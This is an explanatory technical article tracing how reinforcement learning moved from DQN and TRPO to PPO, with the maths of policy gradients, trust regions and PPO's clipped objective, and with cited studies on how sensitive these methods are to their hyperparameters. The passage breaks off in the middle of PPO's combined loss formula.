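# Why PPO became the default algorithm for robotics and for reinforcement learning from human feedback

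## Reinforcement learning, hyperparameters and the meanings of robustness

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It became the default choice for training robots in simulation and for fine-tuning language models on human preferences, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The common explanation is that PPO is robust to its hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before training, such as the learning rate. PPO has 24 of these, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024). But people mean several different things by "robust", and PPO's popularity might instead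 be due to simulations that take little compute, shared code or the habits of one laboratory. This section uses the example of a walking robot to define the terms needed to judge the explanation.

### A robot that learns to walk

Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test. According to the *Humanoid* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a public collection of such tasks, the learning program acts once every 0.015 seconds of simulated time. At each step, it receives 348 numbers describing the robot (positions, velocities, forces and so on) and returns 17 numbers that set the torques at the joints. An attempt, called an episode, ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres, which usually means the robot has fallen.

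The *policy* is the network that takes what the program observes and assigns a probability to each possible action. For Humanoid, the network typically outputs an average torque for each joint, and the program draws the torque at random from a bell curve around that average. Without this randomness, the robot would never try anything new. A language model is also a policy, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

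After each step the simulator returns a *reward*. In Humanoid this is 5 points for staying upright, plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus small charges for large torques and hard contacts. The *return* is the total over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The exact reward matters a great deal. A lecture from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on deep reinforcement learning, uses a humanoid rewarded only for forward velocity. In its early attempts, falling forwards scores better than falling backwards, so training encourages the robot to fall forwards. In Gymnasium's version of the task, falling forwards is a worse strategy than standing still, which earns about 5,000 points over a full episode before discounting.

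The return for an episode reveals little about which of its 1,000 actions helped. Two further quantities, which OpenAI's *Part 1* of its introductory course defines, deal with this. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return to expect from that state onwards if the robot goes on following its current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the robot takes a particular action $a$ first. The *advantage* is the difference:

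$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that from a mid-stride posture the policy collects another 3,000 points on average, but 3,200 if it starts with a hard push from the left knee. That push has an advantage of 200. Nobody knows these averages exactly, so PPO and many other algorithms train a second network, the *value network* or critic, to predict $V(s)$.

The *policy gradient* puts the pieces together. Schulman and colleagues estimate it from a batch of steps. With $N$ steps in the batch, and with their average written out as a sum, the estimate is

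$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ and averages over the batch. The program then moves the weights along $\hat g$ by an amount that depends on the *step size*, also called the learning rate. This update makes actions more probable if they turned out better than average and less probable if they turned out worse.

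The baseline used to judge what is "better than average" affects more than the noise in this estimate. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on a toy problem with three choices, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They subtracted either a low or a high baseline from the reward, chosen so that both produced the same noise. All fifteen runs with the high baseline ended at the best choice. With the low one, almost anything the policy tried looked good, and runs quickly settled on a single choice, sometimes the wrong one.

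### Why the step size is hard to set

A supervised learner, such as an image classifier, trains on a fixed set of labelled examples. When OpenAI announced PPO, it wrote that supervised learning gives excellent results with relatively little tuning, whereas policy gradient methods are sensitive to step size, because steps that are too small make progress "hopelessly slow" and steps that are too large let noise overwhelm the signal or cause performance to collapse.

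Much of the difference arises because in reinforcement learning the policy being trained generates its own data. If an oversized update damages an image classifier, the next batch of images is as good as the last and helps correct the network. If an oversized update leaves Humanoid leaning too far forward, the next batch consists of short episodes that end in falls, with hardly any walking to learn from. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of a popular code library, calls this a vicious circle. Chung and colleagues produced one in about the simplest setting possible, a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. They used a variant of the policy gradient with a deliberately poor baseline, and the share of runs that locked onto the worthless option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as they increased the step size. The problem disappeared when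 they made sure that the program kept trying both options often enough.

The user also has no reliable sign that training is going wrong. In supervised learning, a rising loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is such a sign. Policy gradient code also computes a loss, but OpenAI's *Extra Material* on implementation explains that the slope of this loss gives the right direction for improvement only at the current weights and with fresh data. After one step the loss has no connection to performance, so a program can keep reducing it while the robot gets worse.

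Nor does a small change in the weights guarantee a small change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization* page warns that a single bad step can collapse a policy for this reason. A better yardstick is the *KL divergence*, which compares the action probabilities themselves:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they move apart. For continuous quantities such as torques, an integral replaces the sum. If the policy draws the torque for one of the robot's knees from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the average torque by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, the same move gives 50. Policies usually become less random during training, so a shift that was harmless early on can change the policy drastically later. PPO is one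 of several algorithms that try to keep each new policy close to the old one.

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, doubt that this is enough. They built a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 point and a distant goal worth 10, and tried 800 random step sizes in each of several set-ups. Step sizes below the best one mostly slowed learning. Larger ones sharply increased training times, and many runs never found a near-optimal policy. Successful runs also had sudden drops in performance, but recovered. The failed runs differed in that the policy became almost deterministic before it discovered the distant goal, and then stopped exploring. Requiring every update to improve the policy would not prevent this, because settling on the nearby goal is an improvement.

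The same cliff appeared with PPO, both in the toy world and, broadly, on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Lost exploration explains only some of the failures. Some neural networks failed even with small steps, and on Ant the very largest steps seem to have simply caused divergence. The best step size lies just short of the unreliable region or slightly inside it, which is awkward for users.

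### Reusing data, and two ways to count the cost

The average in the policy gradient formula runs over actions that the current policy chose. An *on-policy* algorithm such as PPO therefore learns only from data from the current or a very recent policy, and then discards it. An *off-policy* algorithm also learns from older data, which it usually stores in a replay buffer. Examples are Deep Q-Network (DQN), which became known for playing Atari games, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common choice for robot control.

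Reusing data tends to improve *sample efficiency*, meaning the algorithm needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given result. This can decide the choice of algorithm for a physical robot, where every step takes real time and causes wear. In simulation, a computer can run many copies of the robot at once, so the user may care more about *wall-clock time*, which is how long training takes regardless of how much data it uses.

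An algorithm that needs fewer training steps can still take longer to train. In *E2DRL* (2026), a project on obstacle avoidance for four-legged robots, PPO needed 67 million steps before its success rate levelled off, while SAPO, a method that uses a differentiable simulator, needed 16 million. Yet PPO finished in 166 minutes and SAPO in 344 on the same hardware, because PPO ran nearly nine times as many steps per minute. The order was the same under two other definitions of when training had converged.

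Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, a broader comparison over 18 control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, but PPO with parallel simulation often reached competitive performance sooner. They tested each algorithm in its commonly used form, and few people run SAC or TD-MPC2 with massive parallelism, so the result is good evidence about ordinary practice but weaker evidence about what the off-policy methods could do.

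### Four meanings of "robust to hyperparameters"

Suppose an engineer has found PPO settings with which Humanoid walks. At least four different experiments could then earn PPO the word "robust".

| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | PPO is robust if |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The hyperparameters | One setting gives good results on many tasks |
| A hyperparameter, by a modest amount | The task | Results stay close to those of the default |
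| The random seed | The task and the hyperparameters | Few runs fail |
| The reward | The robot and the hyperparameters | Training still succeeds |

Robustness can also mean that an algorithm keeps working when the task changes. Schulman and colleagues used the word this way when they defined robust as "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning". Adkins and colleagues measure hyperparameter sensitivity as the gap between an algorithm's results when tuned for each task and its results with the best single setting. They tried 625 PPO settings on two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah (a runner) and Swimmer. One setting came near the top on HalfCheetah but did poorly on Swimmer, while another was in the top quarter on both. A good shared setting existed, but somebody who tuned on HalfCheetah alone could easily have missed it. According to Stable-Baselines3, PPO normally needs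 little tuning, but nobody should expect the defaults to work everywhere. It gives the same advice about SAC, a rival algorithm, so the common explanation that PPO needs little tuning cannot by itself account for why people preferred it.

*SoK* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, started from the default PPO settings in Stable-Baselines3 and changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping, one at a time. It trained twenty agents for each version, and final performance differed drastically between versions. Two of the altered versions were still improving when training stopped, so some of the gap may reflect differences in learning speed. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes PPO as very sensitive to hyperparameters, although its best PPO runs did well on one of the tasks.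 However, that test used a wide range of learning rates, spanning a factor of a hundred.

Sensitivity to hyperparameters also depends on the task. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), results on HalfCheetah varied widely with the settings, while results on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing problem, were stable across most of the range. A benchmark full of easy tasks will therefore make any algorithm look more robust than it is on harder ones.

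**Changing the seed.** A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and action sampling. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC with 100 seeds on each of 59 tasks without changing the settings. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. SAC varied less from run to run, and their supervised image classifiers varied very little. The PPO runs were ten times as long as the SAC runs, and neither algorithm used parallel simulation, so the figures do not apply directly to how robotics engineers use PPO.

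Stable-Baselines3 notes that designing a reward usually takes several rounds, so an engineer will want to know whether the old hyperparameters still work after each revision. If the engineer multiplies every Humanoid reward by ten, the best way to walk stays the same, but the advantages and the plain policy gradient grow tenfold. A step size that worked before is then far too large, unless another part of the program rescales the advantages or the gradient. If the engineer raises only the weight on forward speed, the best gait may itself change, perhaps to a risky sprint. Rescaling does not help with that, because the robot now has a different problem to solve.

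Evidence for robustness in one of these senses is not evidence for the others. A setting can succeed on twenty tasks and still be close to the sharp drop in performance that Jordan and colleagues found, where a slightly larger step makes it fail. Performance can also vary little around the best setting for each task, while those best settings differ so much that no single one works for every task. It is easy to overlook differences between seeds in such comparisons. Adkins and colleagues discarded settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged over the runs that did not diverge. This is reasonable when the aim is to measure tolerance of tuning, but it leaves some of the failures out of the score. They also concede that their five tasks may differ too little in reward size to show the benefit of one of the rescaling methods they tested.

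## 2013 to 2016: what DQN and TRPO asked of their users

PPO had two famous predecessors. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), introduced at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015, learned to play Atari games and to make simulated robots walk. The papers introducing them reported that both algorithms needed little tuning, which is also the usual explanation for PPO's success. If DQN and TRPO did need little tuning, people must have had other reasons to switch to PPO.

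### How DQN learns

DQN trains a network to estimate $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then playing as well as possible. (The $Q(s,a)$ of the previous section assumed that the program would keep following its current policy.) If the estimates are good, the program can play well by picking the action with the highest value, so DQN has no policy network.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their network the last four frames of the game, which they shrank to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network had one output for each joystick action, and the games had between 4 and 18 of these, so one pass through the network produced the values of all of them. Training repeats four steps:

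1. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with some probability, the exploration rate, it acts at random. This rate fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames.
3. It draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target for each one: $$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$
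4. It adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between $y$ and its current estimate $Q(s,a)$.

Suppose a move in Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. If the network had predicted 5 for the move, the update raises that estimate toward 5.95.

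DQN can learn from old data, whichever policy gathered it, because the target depends only on what happened in the game and on a newly computed maximum over the next actions. With one batch of 32 for every new step, an average experience contributes to about 32 updates, and this reuse makes DQN sample-efficient. Drawing experiences at random also separates consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and mixes data from many past policies. Without this mixture, as Mnih and colleagues point out, a program whose current policy favors moving left would train mostly on situations from the left side of the screen, and this feedback can leave it stuck or make the weights diverge. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a version of DQN that replayed some experiences more often than others beat the version that drew them uniformly on 41 of 49 games.

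### The trouble with learning from predictions

The target in step 3 contains the network's own prediction for the next screen. That screen usually looks almost the same as the current one, so an update that raises the estimate for the current screen tends to raise the estimate for the next. This raises the target, which pushes the estimate up again. Combining a neural network, targets built from its own predictions, and data from other policies is risky enough that researchers call it the deadly triad. In practice, the estimates rarely grow without limit; it is more common for them to shoot up and later recover.

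The version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 therefore has two copies of the network. The program trains one copy and uses the other, the target network, only to compute $y$. The target network stays frozen for a while, and then the program overwrites it with the newly trained weights. Slides from a course at Duke University (2025) reproduce the scores that DQN reached with and without the two devices:

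| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone accounts for most of the gain in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. It accounts for a little under half in River Raid and only about a fifth in Seaquest, so the gain in those two games depends much more on using replay and the target network together.

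Random errors in the network's estimates also push the target upwards, because the target uses the maximum estimate. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network estimates them at 9 and 11, the maximum is 11. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that DQN sometimes overestimates action values substantially, even in Atari games without randomness, which should suit it well. This can make it harder to tell whether training is working. Mnih and colleagues found the average game score too noisy to show steady progress and recommended the average predicted value as a smoother measure, but a rise in that value could be partly due to growing overestimation.

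### DQN's results and its claim to need no tuning

In 2013 DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games, and an expert human player on three of them, Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind the human on games that require longer plans, such as Q\*bert, where it averaged 1,952 points against 18,900. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the 2015 version outperformed previous machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on over half. It also says that DQN worked "out of the box", with the same architecture and tuning parameters for every game.

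DQN showed tolerance of tuning, as the previous section defined it, across 49 games, which is a large test. Part of that tolerance came from changing the tasks. Atari games score on very different scales, so during training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. That made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but it removed the difference between large and small rewards. The same change would ruin training on Humanoid, because the robot would earn 1 point per step whether it ran or stood still.

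One setting did have to change for Space Invaders in 2013. The program chose a new action only on every fourth frame, and the game's lasers blink, so they were invisible on those frames. Somebody had to look at the game to notice this, and the developers then switched to every third frame.

### Why a few joystick moves are easier than many joints

Picking the highest of 18 numbers takes almost no time. A robot's joint, by contrast, can receive any torque within a range, so there is no list of actions to compare. The obvious remedy is to allow only a few torques per joint. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, worked out what this means for an arm with seven joints. Even with only three levels for each (full force one way, nothing, full force the other way), the number of combinations is

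$$3^7 = 2{,}187$$

With three levels per joint, Humanoid's 17 torques have $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, combinations. DQN needs an output for each one, and since its last hidden layer had 256 units, the output layer would have about 33 billion weights. The program would also have to try enough of the combinations to learn their values. Three levels are too coarse for delicate movements, and ten levels per joint would give $10^{17}$ combinations. Discretising also discards useful structure, because nothing built into the network represents a gentle push as lying between no push and a hard one.

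Keeping the torques continuous also makes the maximum hard to compute, because the program would have to search for the best action each time it acted, and again for each of the 32 stored steps in every update. Lillicrap and colleagues considered this too slow to be practical with large networks.

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) avoids the search by using a second network. One network estimates the value of an action, much as in DQN, and the other outputs a single action. The slope of the value estimate shows how to change the torques to increase the value, and training shifts the second network's output in that direction. DDPG keeps DQN's replay buffer and target networks, but it updates the target networks gradually instead of holding them fixed between periodic updates. Without target networks, DDPG learned very poorly on many tasks.

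DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same hyperparameters. It learned nearly all of them within 2.5 million steps, about a twentieth of what DQN needed for good Atari results. But some of its runs on a car-racing game never learned a sensible policy, and it was built only for continuous actions. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) returned to discrete levels but chose them one joint at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. With three levels per joint, Humanoid then requires 17 choices among 3 options instead of one choice among 129 million.

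### TRPO and the surrogate objective

A policy gradient method avoids the maximum altogether, because its network outputs the action probabilities directly, for joystick moves and torques alike. The difficulty is the step size. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set out to find how far one can change a policy and still be sure that it improves. (John Schulman was also the first author of the PPO paper two years later.)

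They started from an exact formula for the expected return $\eta$ of a new policy:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{new}}(s)$ measures how often the new policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The new policy is better if, in the states it visits, it favours actions with a positive advantage under the old one. But we don't know which states it will visit until we run it. A longer stride may look good in every posture Humanoid has reached so far and still tip it into a forward lean it has never been in.

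The *surrogate objective* $L$ replaces $\rho_{\text{new}}$ with $\rho_{\text{old}}$, the visits of the old policy, for which the program has data. It has the same value and the same slope as the true return at the old weights, so it is accurate for small changes. In practice the program estimates it, up to a constant, from a batch of $N$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, \hat A_t$$

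The fraction is the *probability ratio*, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which gathered the data. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.12, the ratio is 1.2 and the action's advantage counts for 20% more.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues then proved a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be:

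$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact. But the penalty is far too large for this to be practical. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty weight $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. For an update with a KL divergence of 0.01, the penalty would be 396 times $A_{\max}$, while the surrogate could rise by at most 100 times $A_{\max}$. The algorithm would therefore never make an update of this size, although TRPO routinely does.

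### From the theory to a usable update

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states in the batch, at or below a number $\delta$. Averaging is a second departure from the theory, which concerns the worst state, but a limit on every state would be impractical. On the balancing task where the developers could test it, the worst-state version learned somewhat more slowly than the averaged one.

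TRPO first computes the gradient $g$ of the surrogate. It then approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function, with curvature matrix $F$, of the change in the weights. The best direction $x$ under this approximation solves $Fx = g$. Because $F$ has a row and a column for every weight, it would have over a billion entries even for the paper's small Atari network, which has 33,500 weights. TRPO avoids building $F$ by using the *conjugate gradient* method, which improves a guess for $x$ step by step. Ten steps were enough, and each requires only the product of $F$ with one vector.

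The length of the update follows from $\delta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{x^{\top} F x}}\; x$$

Because this calculation is approximate, TRPO finishes with a *line search*. It tries the full step, checks the actual surrogate and KL divergence on the batch, and keeps shortening the step until the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within the limit. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

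### What the limit δ spares the user

When the engineer multiplies every Humanoid reward by ten, the gradient $g$ and $x$ both become ten times as large, but the square root becomes ten times smaller, so the update stays the same. With a fixed penalty weight, the surrogate grows tenfold while the penalty stays the same, so the update becomes about ten times as long and its KL divergence about a hundred times as large. The user would have to find a new weight. Schulman and colleagues later wrote that it is hard to choose one weight that works across different problems, or even throughout a single problem, because conditions change as the policy learns.

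Unlike a fixed step size in the weights, the limit also allows smaller changes in the average action as the policy becomes less random. If a single joint's torque is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\delta = 0.01$ allows the average torque to move by about 0.014. At a standard deviation of 0.01, it allows only about 0.0014.

The TRPO paper tested this on three simulated bodies: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. TRPO learned all three gaits with $\delta = 0.01$. The most similar rival, the natural policy gradient, uses the same direction $x$ but a fixed penalty weight. Even with the best step size from a range tried, it never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward. This is fairly strong evidence for the limit, since TRPO kept the same limit and still did better than a tuned method, though it comes from five runs per method.

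Even so, $\delta$ was only one of several settings. The swimmer's policy had 30 hidden units and trained on 50,000 simulation steps per update, while the hopper's had 50 units and trained on a million steps. Even with a limit on each update, a policy can still stop exploring too soon through a series of small steps, the failure that Jordan and colleagues studied.

The developers also used the same $\delta$ for Atari, where they compared their scores with those of the 2013 DQN. They tried two ways of collecting data. The *single path* method plays ordinary episodes. The *vine* method returns to selected points of an episode and tries several actions from each, which gives better estimates of the advantages but requires a simulator that can be reset to any state.

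| Game | DQN | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,425 | 860 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 168 | 10.8 | 34.2 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 535 | 431 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | 20.9 | 20.9 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 1,974 | 7,733 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,909 | 788 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 568 | 450 | 3,690 |

TRPO was competitive on most games and very poor on Breakout. The developers ran it only once per game and warned that scores vary widely between runs, so the small differences mean little. The table does show that a single algorithm could both play video games and control simulated robots.

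### The price of TRPO

TRPO is a second-order method, meaning that it uses curvature as well as the gradient. Each product with $F$ takes about as much computation as a gradient, so ten of them per update would take up more than 90% of the computation. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) list these repeated products as a disadvantage of TRPO, although they also confirm that it keeps to its KL limit precisely. But TRPO's developers had already reduced the total to roughly the computation of one extra gradient by using only a tenth of the data for the products, as the original paper describes. Computing time alone is therefore a weaker reason to abandon TRPO than people often suppose, at least for networks of the size common in 2015.

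The code was a bigger burden. A first-order method needs only the gradient, which the user can pass to a standard optimiser from any deep learning library. A TRPO user also had to write or borrow code for the products with $F$, the conjugate gradient routine and the line search. Schulman and colleagues called TRPO "relatively complicated" when they proposed PPO.

They also objected that TRPO does not suit two kinds of network. The first uses dropout, a common technique that switches off random units on each pass. Two passes through an unchanged policy can then give different probabilities, so the KL divergence that TRPO uses to set the length of every step is partly noise. The second serves as both policy and value network. The original TRPO had no value network and added up the rewards that followed each action, but later versions usually included one. Sharing layers is attractive when the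 input is an image, since both networks have to recognise the same objects, such as a ball and paddle. However, TRPO's update does not include the value network's prediction error, and a separate update to the shared layers would change the policy without being constrained by the KL limit.

TRPO also used a lot of data. It is an on-policy method, so it gathered a new batch for every update, and training the hopper took 200 updates of a million steps each. DDPG solved nearly all of its tasks in about 2.5 million steps, though the bodies and rewards were not identical to TRPO's. Lillicrap and colleagues judged TRPO "significantly less data efficient", perhaps because it does not learn the values of actions.

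In 2016, no first-order method handled both discrete and continuous actions as reliably as TRPO, so a user who wanted the same program to play Breakout and make Humanoid walk had an awkward choice. DQN and DDPG were first-order methods that reused old data, but DQN needed a short list of actions and DDPG needed continuous ones. The plain policy gradient was also first-order and worked with both kinds of action, but the user had to find a safe step size for each task. TRPO worked with both and controlled the step, but it required second-order calculations and placed restrictions on the network.

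## 2017: PPO's clipped objective and the first evidence for it

OpenAI designed PPO to limit the size of each update, as TRPO does, but without TRPO's second-order calculations or restrictions on network architecture. PPO works with both discrete actions, such as joystick moves, and continuous ones, such as torques. It takes many small steps on each batch of data, whereas TRPO takes one large step. The experiments Schulman and colleagues published with PPO are the earliest evidence for the claim that it needs little tuning.

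### One round of training

PPO repeats the following round until training ends:

1. $N$ copies of the robot or game, called actors, run the current policy for $T$ steps each, which gives a batch of $NT$ steps.
2. The program estimates the advantage of every action in the batch.
3. It divides the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass through the batch is an epoch, and PPO makes several.
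4. It discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

On Atari, 8 actors played 128 steps each, for a batch of 1,024 steps. PPO trained on each batch for three epochs in minibatches of 256, which makes 12 gradient steps per batch. On small robot tasks, it trained on each batch of 2,048 steps for ten epochs in minibatches of 64, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch.

Taking several gradient steps on the same data is not justified with the plain policy gradient, because after the first step the data come from a slightly older policy. Schulman and colleagues found that doing so often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore needs a way to limit how far the policy changes during the later steps.

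### Estimating the advantages

For step 2, PPO uses *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested with TRPO two years before PPO. It starts from the value network's prediction error at a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value network predicts 500 points from Humanoid's current posture. The robot pushes off with its left knee and earns 6 points, and the network predicts 510 from the new posture. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the prediction error is $6 + 0.99 \times 510 - 500 = 10.9$, so the push looks better than average. But the network may have overestimated the value of the new posture. If the robot stumbles on the next step, earns 6 points and lands in a posture from which the network predicts 495, the next error is $6 + 0.99 \times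 495 - 510 = -13.95$.

The estimator adds up the errors and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The hyperparameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error counts, and the push gets an advantage of 10.9. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first two terms add up to about −2.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions for later states cancel out, leaving the rewards the robot collected minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is right on average even if the value network is wrong, but it is noisy because the rewards also depend on hundreds of later actions. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but introduces bias when the value network is wrong.

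PPO's usual values are $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. With these values, an error 50 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second in Humanoid, has less than 5% of the weight of the first error. PPO also cuts off the sum at the end of each actor's $T$ steps and uses the value network to predict the rest.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 when balancing a pole, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when teaching a simulated biped to walk. When the biped had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. The researchers concluded that a value between 0.9 and 0.99 is usually best, whereas $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and poor performance. Users of both PPO and TRPO can probably keep the same $\lambda$ when moving between such tasks, so this is no reason to prefer PPO.

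### The clipped objective

PPO starts from TRPO's surrogate objective. Write $w_t$ for the probability ratio at step $t$. The clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_t \min\Big(w_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

The sum runs over all the steps in the batch. The clip function leaves ratios between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ as they are and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. These are the four cases in which the ratio has left it:

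| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 (clipped) | Removed |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 (unclipped) | Kept |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 (clipped) | Removed |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 (unclipped) | Kept |

When a good action has become 30% more likely, its term in the objective is 2.4, and it would still be 2.4 if the action were 50% more likely, so the term's gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero when a bad action has become 30% less likely.

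A bad action can also become 30% *more* likely, for example because an update for one posture changed the network's behaviour in a similar one. The clipped term is constant here too, so on its own it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. Taking the minimum keeps the unclipped −2.6, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) states the rule that a step contributes a gradient if its ratio $w_t$ is within the range or if $(w_t - 1)\hat A_t \le 0$.

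Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so clipping can make a difference only from the second gradient step on. It removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the range but does not pull the ratio back. Because the network's weights affect the probability of every action, gradients from other samples can still carry a ratio from 1.3 to 1.5 or beyond. Tan and colleagues point out that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the range, so clipping does not define a formal trust region, unlike TRPO's limit. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of ratios as high as 40 on some tasks. Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause of PPO's gains.

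Schulman and colleagues showed that clipping can produce updates of a sensible size. In the first update on the one-legged hopper, the clipped objective was highest at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy. TRPO limited each update on its hopper to a divergence of 0.01.

If the policy and value networks share layers, the program has to train both with one objective:

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S$$

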